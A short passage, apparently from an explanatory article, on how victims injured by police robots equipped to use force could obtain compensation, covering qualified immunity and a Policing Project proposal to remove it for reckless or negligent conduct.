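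Victims also need a way to obtain compensation. In the United States, officers are often immune from damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which usually requires an earlier court decision in a similar case. For a new weapon, there may be no such decision. The Policing Project suggests removing this immunity for reckless or negligent conduct when a robot equipped to use force injures someone. That could make departments more careful about buying these robots, although their insurers or taxpayers would probably pay most of the damages.
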